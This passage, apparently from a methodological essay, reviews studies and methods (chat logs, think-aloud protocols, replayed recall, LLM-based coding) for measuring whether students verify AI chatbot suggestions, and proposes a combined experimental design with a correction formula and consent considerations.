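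A pattern called "delegate-then-verify" sounds much closer to active verification. A student asks the chatbot to do a task, such as writing code, and her next message contains the result of running it, such as output or an error. Lin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction*, coded 2,243 messages that 136 statistics undergraduates sent to Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, during a data mining course. The pattern made up 3.7 per cent of the transitions between messages among the students with the highest final grades and 0.9 per cent among those with the lowest. Results also appeared in 14.5 per cent of the high achievers' messages, against 5.1 per cent of the low achievers'.

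A student who returns with a result has almost certainly run some code, which is better evidence of a check than most chat logs offer. But the indicator mainly detects code that went wrong. A student who runs the chatbot's code and finds that the output matches a value she has worked out has no reason to report back, so the chat doesn't record her check. High achievers may also have attempted harder tasks and run into more errors.

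Pasting an error message into a chatbot can also be a way to avoid thinking about it. Lin and colleagues found three such messages in a row only among students with better grades. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the four people who repeatedly had an AI assistant debug or verify their code scored lowest on the quiz afterwards. The two results don't directly conflict, since one concerns course grades and the other a quiz taken without AI on material just learned. Together they suggest that researchers need to know what students did with the diagnosis as well as whether they asked for one.

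Prior ability explains some of the differences that Lin and colleagues observed. When they repeated part of the analysis accounting for students' grades from the previous term, the groups no longer differed significantly in the level of the goals expressed in their messages, such as remembering a fact or evaluating a result. The groups still differed in how far their inquiries progressed from noticing a problem towards trying out a solution (p = 0.011). However, coders placed 75 per cent of all messages in the earliest stage and only 4 per cent in the last, so this difference concerns a small part of what students wrote.

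Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati, in *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, used students' own records instead of automatic logs. The 68 students read and criticised research papers each week, and those who used AI had to submit their prompts and its output. Only 23 reported using AI. They could ask it for summaries, ideas or whole answers, or ask it to confirm that their own draft met the requirements. In that last case, the AI was checking the student's work, as it was with the German pupils.

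On the first midterm exam, taken without AI, students who had used it for earlier assignments averaged 71 per cent and the others 80 per cent. By the third exam, users averaged 80 per cent and non-users 82, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Park and colleagues think students learned to fit AI into their studies better, though non-users may have had less room to improve. One heavy user, who asked for nearly every kind of help except complete answers, rose from 69 to 79 per cent over the three exams. Another, who asked only for summaries, fell from 65 to 38. That student may have trusted the summaries without checking them against the papers, or may have had trouble with the course for other reasons. Because students had to submit the AI's output, someone could compare the summaries with the papers to find out how often the summaries were wrong.

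### High and low performers

Comparing what students received with what they handed in can show which suggestions they rejected. Xu, Hu and colleagues made this comparison in *The discerning principal* for Chinese undergraduates who designed a teaching unit with a chatbot of their choice. They coded a student's use of AI content as full if she used it directly, partial if she used selected parts, exploratory if she developed her own idea from it, and non-uptake if she used none of it. They then compared the 12 students whose designs scored highest with the 12 whose designs scored lowest.

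They describe the high performers as judging the output by explicit standards and using rejection as quality control. If so, these students were verifying the chatbot's suggestions. But the uptake codes do not record the quality of the suggestions students rejected. The code for non-uptake applies both when a student discards a weak idea because it fails the course's criteria and when a student discards a good one because, like Omar, she has already settled on another. Messages in which students explain what is wrong with a response can help separate these cases. To show that the high performers judged well, and did not just reject more, researchers would also need independent ratings of the suggestions.

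Comparing only the students with the best and worst designs makes differences easier to see, but the results are harder to generalise. It leaves out more than half of the students, among whom the differences may be much weaker or absent. Good designers may also reject more suggestions because they know more about teaching, in which case advising weaker students to reject more would not help them.

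According to the Russian magazine Afisha Daily, a study in the journal *SAGE Open* followed 90 master's students in education over two semesters. They worked in teams of five, 18 teams in all, with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools. Over time, students as a whole copied finished responses less often and asked the AI more often to compare options or check whether answers were reliable. Among low achievers, however, the share of interactions in which students checked and reworked the AI's responses fell from 33.2 to 8.9 per cent.

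The researchers interpret the fall as a loss of metacognitive control, meaning that students stopped planning and evaluating their own work. A related concern is best known as "metacognitive laziness", a term from the title of Fan and colleagues' (2025) paper, *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*. Zheng and colleagues cite the paper for the worry that students put in less mental effort and use AI to get quick solutions.

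A log can show that students did less, but calling this laziness requires evidence about why. The 8.9 per cent share combines checking and reworking, so it doesn't show how much either declined. In a team, one student may check a response that another requested, perhaps without using the AI again. The study had no control group, and the press report doesn't mention measuring whether the AI's responses were correct. If the responses became more reliable or better suited to the task over the year, some decline in reworking would be reasonable, though that would not explain why high achievers continued to evaluate them critically.

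### Language models that code the logs

Coding thousands of messages by hand takes so long that researchers increasingly use language models to do it. How well the models do depends first on whether people can apply the codes consistently. After four rounds of coding and discussion, Jin and colleagues' coders agreed on 83.6 per cent of the codes for asking and 71.6 per cent of those for using the response, before any correction for chance. If both coders had labelled 60 per cent of responses passive, 20 per cent active and 20 per cent constructive, they would have agreed on 44 per cent by chance, and the 71.6 per cent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.5.

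Categories that seem clear on paper can be unreliable when researchers first apply them. In the study by Park and colleagues, two researchers independently coded how students had used AI, and their agreement was no better than chance. They then redefined the categories and settled every case by discussion. This gave them a single set of codes, but it didn't show that two people working separately would assign the same ones.

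Jin and colleagues tested six language models on 150 of their segments. They report an F1 score for the passive codes, which is high only if a model finds most of the passive segments and is usually right when it labels a segment passive. The best scores were 0.81 for asking and 0.76 for using. Jin and colleagues describe these as comparable to agreement between people, but each F1 score covers only the passive code, while the human figures cover all three codes. Over all three, the best models matched the human labels in 72 per cent of segments for asking and 63 per cent for using. People agreed with each other in 84 and 72 per cent. For both people and models, how students used a response was harder to judge than how they asked, although use matters most for detecting checks.

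Abdelghani and colleagues tested their model more carefully than most. They instructed Gemini 3.1 Pro using 72 messages that people had already coded, and kept another 126 for the final test. An expert who had not seen the model's codes labelled those 126 afresh. Kappa was 0.65 for the four types of request and 0.84 when the researchers combined them into the two groups they needed for their main result. It was only 0.41 for the stages of mathematical modelling, so they left those codes out of the analysis.

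The task was harder in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4 interpreted 7,315 events from the notebooks of 28 students analysing data with Gemini's help. The model grouped the events into steps, judged whether each step had succeeded, and identified what the students had used AI for and where they had missed a chance to use it. One of the researchers reviewed a tenth of the results and judged 75 per cent of all labels and 71 per cent of the labels about AI use to be correct. A reviewer who sees existing labels may accept some that they would not have chosen if they had coded the same material without seeing them.

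Ma and colleagues conclude that students often missed opportunities to use AI for explanation and evaluation. They used a language model to identify these missed opportunities from the logs, which required it to judge what each student should have done. Their scheme defines evaluation as asking the AI to criticise a result, so a student who saw for herself that a chart was wrong could appear to have missed a chance to evaluate it. The researchers also excluded students who had used other AI tools or whose logs were shorter than the median, so the remaining students may have been unusually willing to work with the built-in assistant.

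Labelling errors by the model matter most when it is looking for something rare, such as incorrect responses from a good chatbot. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels matched those of human experts more than 85 per cent of the time, but they had only about 25 conversations left for this test. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 30 of 300 conversations, and the model correctly labels 90 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones. It will find 27 of the wrong conversations but also label 27 of the 270 right ones as wrong, so half of the 54 it labels wrong will actually be right.

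If students in this example follow 80 per cent of the sound responses and 40 per cent of the flawed ones, the true gap is 40 percentage points, but the gap calculated from the labels would be slightly less than 20. Such labelling errors could therefore hide some of the students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in the quiz study. Someone who knew the subject could largely solve the problem by reading only the 56 responses labelled incorrect.

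## How the two kinds of evidence are compared and combined

When researchers record speech and logs from the same students, they can compare the two moment by moment to check how reliable a log indicator is. Most such comparisons come from research on self-regulated learning and don't involve AI suggestions. They show that the two records often disagree, and that the error is sometimes in the speech record.

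### Matching speech with actions

Fan, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed comparison in *Towards investigating the validity of measurement of self-regulated learning*. They gave 44 students at a Dutch university 45 minutes to write a short essay about schools in 2035 using texts supplied on screen. The students thought aloud while software logged their page visits, mouse movements and typing.

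The researchers wrote rules that sorted sequences of logged actions into seven categories of activity, such as planning, first reading and evaluation. For example, opening the planning tool counted as planning in the first 15 minutes and as monitoring after that. Coders applied the same categories to the students' speech. The researchers then put both records on one timeline and calculated a *match rate*, which is the time for which speech and log had the same category, divided by the time for which both had any category.

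The median match rate was 39 per cent for the 32 students whose data the researchers used to develop the rules. They then looked for the causes of the mismatches. They had assumed that students who highlighted text were organising the material, but the students' speech suggested that most were just reading. After the researchers revised the rules, the median rose to 54 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected because the revisions were based on these students' speech. A fairer test used 12 other students, whose median rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

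This is less impressive than it sounds, because students spent most of the session reading and writing. A rule that labelled every moment as first reading would have matched roughly 38 to 45 per cent of the coded speech, depending on how we treat remarks coded as "other". So the original rules did no better than a rule that ignored the log. No rule could have matched the speech perfectly, because the coders agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.53 to 0.65). Fan and colleagues suggest that the highest achievable match rate may be about 50 to 60 per cent.

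The overall match rate also barely measures how well the log rules detect checking. The closest category was evaluation, which includes checking whether content is correct. Coders heard it for only 0.11 per cent of the time, or about two minutes across all the sessions, so a set of rules could reach a match rate of 55 per cent without detecting any checking. The original log rules found evaluation for 2.65 per cent of the time. They recorded it when a student went from an irrelevant page to the instructions and then to a relevant page, but only 16 per cent of students' coded speech was evaluation when they did this.

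Another problem is that the match rate leaves out the 42 per cent of the session when the students' speech had no code. If a student silently compared two passages, the comparison counted neither for nor against the log rules.

Sometimes the log was more believable than the speech. When students clicked on a timer to see how long they had left, they mostly kept talking about the text or their essay, and coders identified monitoring in their speech only 13 per cent of the time. Fan and colleagues still counted these clicks as monitoring, because a student can look at the time without mentioning it. This seems right, and it means they used speech as a reference point without treating it as the truth. In a later paper, *Towards a fuller picture*, Fan, Rakovic and colleagues combined the two kinds of data to measure self-regulated learning.

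Other researchers match single logged events with nearby speech. In *Using Multimodal Learning Analytics to Validate Digital Traces of Self-Regulated Learning*, Bernacki, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for remarks within ten seconds before or after each event. According to a summary by Yu, Halpin and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Predictive Learning Sequences in a College Math Course*, more than 80 per cent of events had speech nearby, and the researchers could identify a most common code for ten of the 14 types of event. Neither figure measures agreement, because a remark made within ten seconds of a click may concern something else, and the most common code may still apply to a minority of cases. More reassuringly, the ten types of event also predicted exam results and course grades in ordinary classes.

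A 20-second window would be too wide for most decisions about AI suggestions. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, students who accepted every suggestion without giving reasons spent less than seven seconds on each, so the window would cover about three decisions. Researchers would need the screen recording to tell which suggestion a remark was about.

Yu and colleagues tried to interpret sequences of events instead of single ones. They recorded 49 students who thought aloud during an online mathematics lesson. A sequence of three events lasted 90 seconds on average, long enough to overlap with several remarks, and the way remarks and sequences lined up varied. Students who paused a video, rewound it and paused again tended to do worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.33). These students may have been lost, although rewinding can look like careful checking. The correlations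 are fragile because Yu and colleagues chose six patterns out of 118 for how well they predicted the scores. One of the six, opening the third homework question and leaving it, occurred in only three students.

### Students who talk while they guess

In tutoring software, *gaming the system* means getting through exercises by exploiting the program, for example by guessing repeatedly or clicking through the hints until the answer appears. Researchers usually detect it from logs and treat it as a sign that students have stopped thinking. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, checked this interpretation against what ten students said aloud while using a chemistry tutor. They divided the logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and identified gaming in 39 of them.

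Students talked more when they were gaming, averaging 105 words per clip compared with 74 in the other clips. This difference shrinks from 42 to 18 per cent when we allow for some students being more talkative than others. Students also processed information, for example by reading or restating what was on the screen, in 46 per cent of the gaming clips and 24 per cent of the others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gaming is not simply a lack of mental effort.

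That is probably true, but their coding makes the contrast look stronger than it is. Reading a hint aloud counted as processing information, and overusing hints was one of the signs of gaming. One student read out a hint about where to put a molecular weight and then said, "I'll just put 3204 here." He had taken in the hint, but nothing he said suggests he knew why the number belonged there. The word counts also weren't adjusted for the length of each clip.

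Zhang and colleagues also report that students planned less while gaming. Planning appeared in about eight of the 39 gaming clips and 21 of the other 78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.54 to 0.55, is far too narrow for so few clips.

The study is still a useful warning about AI suggestions. A student who tries one chatbot answer after another until her program passes its tests may look like a guesser in the log, yet talk constantly about error messages. To find out whether she checked an answer, a researcher coding her session has to look at what she compared it with.

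### Coding speech automatically

Ten students is a typical sample for this kind of work because coding speech by hand takes so long. An earlier study of the same chemistry students, *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics* (2023), used software to transcribe the recordings, but people still had to label the transcripts. Zhang, Borchers and colleagues used language models for the labelling in *Using Large Language Models to Detect Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2024). Ren, Nguyen and colleagues continued this work in *Using Large Language Models for Automated Coding of Self-Regulated Learning* (2026).

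Using a language model to code think-aloud recordings can save hundreds of hours. The think-aloud experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues with the Game of 24 produced 4,947 usable recordings, each of one attempt at a problem. Two of the researchers coded 50 by hand, which took an average of eight and a quarter hours, or about ten minutes per attempt. At that rate, coding all the recordings would have taken 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in less than two hours for $74.

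However, all seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders less than the coders agreed with each other. Jin and colleagues describe the overall performance of language models on their chat and code logs as moderate. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to code automatically, because a program can detect impossible steps and send the transcript back to the model for correction, which no program can do for a remark such as "it looks right".

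Automatic coding doesn't help if people say nothing useful. Participants in the Game of 24 study worked at home, and the software prompted them to talk more if they fell silent. Even so, 1,240 of 6,400 recordings (19 per cent) contained nothing relevant to the task, and the researchers excluded them. In a study of AI suggestions, the excluded decisions might include many cases of instant recognition and many guesses, since a student who isn't thinking about a suggestion has little to say about it. Researchers should report how many decisions they drop and whether students accepted flawed suggestions more often in those decisions than in the rest.

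A model that codes well in one setting may fail in another. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Generalize SRL Prediction to New Languages* that automatic coding carried over to new languages within a subject but not from one subject to another. A model tested on chemistry problems would need retesting before coding students' remarks about an essay.

The categories can also cause problems, even if a model applies them correctly. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) labels some of the messages that people sent to an AI assistant "think aloud". The label covered at least two kinds of message. In some, people proposed a move and left the assistant to judge it. In others, they asked why something had happened or what would follow from a move. The assistant was much more likely to supply the correct answer after a proposed move.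 Counting the label as a sign of thinking would miss that people were handing different parts of the thinking to the assistant.

### Why language models cannot stand in for learners

Some researchers use language models to produce think-aloud speech, not just to code what students actually said. *Cognitive Echo* (2025), for example, proposes using models trained on simulated student experiences to make incomplete think-aloud reports more complete and authentic. This would be convenient because most recordings contain long silences.

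Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested how well models imitate students. They used 630 remarks by the ten chemistry students, and each remark was paired with the tutoring software's record of whether the student got the step right. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice. In a second version, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

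The model's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed far more smoothly from what had come before. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with a step-by-step solution of the whole problem. Extra information made this worse. The model's remarks had little in common with what the students said next, but another student in the same position might also have said something quite different, and Borchers and colleagues did not make that comparison.

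They also asked the model how likely the student was to get the step right. Students succeeded on about 36 per cent of steps, but the model's average estimate was 69 per cent with little information and 83 per cent with more. The model was also poor at predicting which steps students would get right. Given one step that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, it gave the right one the higher chance only 53 to 57 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. Its yes-or-no predictions were correct 53 to 54 per cent of the time, whereas always predicting failure would have been correct 64 per cent of the time.

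The model gave similar estimates when the researchers ran it twice, but it was still overconfident, so consistency doesn't show that a simulated student is realistic. A smaller open model was also overconfident. Both models worked from short, general instructions. Newer models or models trained on students' speech may do better, but researchers would first have to show this with real recordings.

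A model may mislead research on checking by supplying reasons that the student never had. Lena, the invented statistics student, said nothing for eight seconds before she accepted the advice to report the median. If asked to fill that silence, a model like this one would probably generate a fluent argument about the outlying value of 16. A coder would then record a check, although Lena may not have been thinking about the advice at all. Simulated speech could help researchers test a coding scheme before a study begins, but it is not evidence of how often learners check.

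### A combined design

Since each method misses things that another can pick up, it makes sense to combine them in one experiment. Suppose that 400 students each judge 12 AI suggestions. The experiment could work like this:

1. **Plant errors for everyone.** Each student sees eight sound and four flawed suggestions, matched for length and tone and in random order. They appear one at a time, so that the researchers can tell which suggestion an action or remark belongs to.
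2. **Log everyone.** The software records when each suggestion appears, what the student tests, opens or edits, and what she decides. The researchers keep the students who hardly use the AI in the analysis.
3. **Ask a random 100 to think aloud.** Coders first mark checks without seeing the log indicator's results or knowing which suggestions are flawed. They then learn where the flaws are and judge whether each reason was relevant.
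4. **Let the other 300 work in silence.** The difference between the two groups in logged behaviour and in decisions shows how much talking changes them.
5. **Replay the log for 100 of the silent students.** Once their decisions are locked, a researcher shows each student what she did, without revealing whether she was right. The researcher stops at a few suggestions and asks what she was thinking, then what any test or source had shown.

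The second step matters because log studies often leave out light users. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) excluded students who had sent fewer than five prompts through the course's own AI tool, which left 71 of 166. This was reasonable for studying how students ask for help, but it would distort an estimate of how often a whole class checks AI suggestions.

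Coding the speech takes the most time. A hundred students would make 1,200 decisions, and one person would need 200 hours to code them at ten minutes per decision. Researchers could code half the decisions by hand and use those codes to test a language model before it codes the rest.

The silent group has to be large enough for the study to detect a meaningful difference. Suppose the share of suggestions that students test varies between students with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With 100 students thinking aloud and 300 working silently, the study would usually detect a difference of about eight points between the groups, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

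Researchers use students who think aloud to estimate how often the log indicator is wrong, then apply those error rates to students who worked in silence. But talking may change how students check. For example, a student might work out an answer aloud when she would otherwise have run a test. The replays help reveal this problem. If 80 per cent of the talking students' checks show up in the log but only 60 per cent of the checks that silent students recall do, the error rates may not apply to silent students. Students' recall can also be mistaken.

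### Correcting for an imperfect indicator

Once researchers know how often an indicator is wrong, they can correct the total. Suppose that it flags 40 per cent of the silent students' decisions as verified. From the talking students, the researchers estimate that it catches 80 per cent of true checks (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 70 per cent of decisions without a check (its *specificity*). If *p* is the true share of checked decisions, then

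0.40 = 0.80*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*).

The first part on the right is the checks that the indicator catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20 per cent.

So the students checked half as often as the indicator suggests. For every 100 decisions, the result looks like this:

| | Flagged as verified | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
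| Student checked | 16 | 4 |
| Student did not check | 24 | 56 |

The corrected total still doesn't show which decisions were based on a check. Only 16 of the 40 flagged decisions were, so a teacher who praised every flagged student for checking would be wrong more often than not.

The corrected share depends heavily on the estimated error rates, especially the specificity. If the specificity of 70 per cent was estimated from only 100 unchecked decisions, its true value could plausibly lie between 61 and 79 per cent, and the corrected share between 2 and 32 per cent. With 1,200 coded decisions, of which about 960 were unchecked, the range for the corrected share narrows to between 15 and 24 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater in both cases, because the sensitivity is also an estimate and each student makes several decisions.

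This indicator would flag 30 per cent of decisions even if nobody checked anything. If it flags only 25 per cent, the formula gives an impossible estimate of minus 10 per cent for the share of decisions that were checked. Chance could produce a small negative estimate, but a large one means that the error rates from students who thought aloud don't fit those who worked silently.

Researchers must also use the right error rates in the formula. Fan and colleagues define "specificity" as the share of the log's labels that the speech confirms, which most researchers call *precision*. In the example, precision is 16 out of 40, or 0.40. Using that figure in the formula instead of 0.70 would give a corrected share of minus 100 per cent.

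### When the spoken reports are wrong

The correction treats the coded speech as the truth. If the speech is wrong, the corrected log will be wrong in the same way.

Suppose that students make 1,000 decisions and check 200 of them, but mention only 120 of those checks. The coders mark the other 80 as unchecked. The indicator catches 80 per cent of real checks, so it flags 64 of these 80, and the researchers count all 64 as false alarms. They therefore estimate its specificity as 65 per cent instead of 70. The correction then gives 12 per cent, the share of decisions for which students mentioned a check, instead of the true 20 per cent.

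Speech can also lead to an overestimate. If students mention all 200 checks but also talk as if they had checked another 80 suggestions, the correction gives 28 per cent. The formula in effect estimates how many checks the silent students would have reported if they had talked in the same way.

Even a high rate of agreement between speech and logs does not show that they correctly identify checking. Both miss the check when a student silently recognises an error, and both suggest a check when a student says "let's test it" and runs the test without looking at the result.

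When the log and the think-aloud record disagree, planted errors give researchers independent evidence for believing one over the other. Suppose the log shows that students tested some suggestions, but the students said nothing about doing so. If they accepted 90 per cent of the sound suggestions and 40 per cent of the flawed ones, the coders have probably missed real checks. If they accepted about 80 per cent of both, the tests were probably not real checks. Researchers can make the same comparison for spoken checks that left no trace in the log. Prior knowledge complicates the comparison, because students may be more inclined to run tests on topics they understand, and would then have caught some of the errors even without testing. Without planted errors, researchers would have to rely on theory to choose between the records, as Fan and colleagues did with the timer.

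### Choosing a method

Few projects can afford the whole design. The choice between methods depends partly on whether researchers want to know how students decide or how often they check:

| | Think-aloud protocol | Interaction log | Recall with a replayed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Often 10 to 50; hundreds with automatic coding | Hundreds or more | Dozens |
| Cost | High: a session and hours of coding for each student | Low per student once the software works, but the rules need testing | High: an interview for each student |
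| Intrusion | Talking is an extra task and may change decisions | Slight, unless being recorded worries the student | None while she decides, if she doesn't expect the interview |
| Timing | During the decision | During the decision, to the second | Minutes later or more |
| What counts as proof of a check | She names a criterion and applies it to the suggestion | A test that could have exposed the flaw, and a decision that fits its result | She says what she compared and correctly reports what it showed |
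| Typical errors | Misses silent checks; may prompt extra ones | Misses checks in the head or on other devices; counts empty ones | Forgotten checks; reasons made up to fit the replay |
| Privacy | Records her voice and anything she says by accident | May record unrelated browsing and messages | A researcher goes through her actions with her |

A small think-aloud study is a good first step because it shows which kinds of checking a log would have to capture. Researchers can then build the log indicator and measure its error rates against a sample of the recordings. *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics* mentions that this is limited in schools because a class of students can't all think aloud in the same room.

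### Consent and the effect of being logged

Students can only consent to a recording if they know what it contains. *PointAloud* (2026), which presents a tool that encourages people to talk while they use software, notes the known problem that users of such tools often don't realise what the system is capturing. Logs are at least as hard to picture. A student who agrees to share "usage data" may not expect researchers to know that she deleted a sentence, or that she pasted an answer three seconds after it appeared. Showing her a one-minute replay of her own practice session before she signs would explain the data better than a paragraph on a form.

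Researchers can also collect less data. The mathematics students in the study by Yu and colleagues took part by video call and worked by remote control on the research assistants' computers, which protected their privacy. A log for a study of AI suggestions could cover the task window and record only that a student left it, though it would miss her search for a reference. To record such searches and still protect privacy, researchers could provide a separate browser for the task and tell students to use it for anything they want to look up.

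Audio needs more care, because a voice can identify a student even if the file omits her name. Automatic coding may also mean sending transcripts to an outside company, which researchers can avoid by running a model on the university's own machines. In tests by Wurgaft and colleagues, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two models that anyone can download, agreed with human coders nearly as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

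Researchers often reuse data from one study in another. Jin and colleagues have published their students' chat messages and code edits, and Borchers and colleagues could test GPT-4.1 only because the chemistry recordings from 2023 were available. This is a good use of expensive data. But the ten students in those recordings could hardly have foreseen being compared with a language model released two years later, so consent forms should ask separately about reuse.

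Planted errors also make informed consent difficult. If researchers announce that four of the 12 suggestions are flawed, students will look for four flaws. If researchers say nothing, students consent without knowing an important fact about the task. A common compromise is to tell students that AI suggestions can be wrong and that some details of the study will be explained only at the end. Afterwards, the researchers explain every planted error, so that no student leaves believing one, and let students withdraw their data.

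Knowing about the log may change how students behave. Jin and colleagues describe their method as non-intrusive because it doesn't interrupt students, but a student who knows that someone will see every paste may retype the answer or use another chatbot on her phone. She may also open a source just to be seen opening it. The effect is probably strongest if her teacher can read the log, so it helps if researchers tell students that teachers won't see the log until grades are final, and keep to that.

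None of the studies compared here measured this effect, and the combined design doesn't either, because the silent students also know about the log. Logging some students in secret would be unethical, but researchers could get every student's consent and then show a random half a permanent "recording" sign during the task. If the students who see the sign open more sources but accept just as many flawed suggestions, some of the extra visits are probably for show. If the sign makes no difference, that is only weak evidence that logging doesn't change behavior, because students in both halves have read the consent form. Both halves also exclude students who refuse to take part, who may include some of those who check least.
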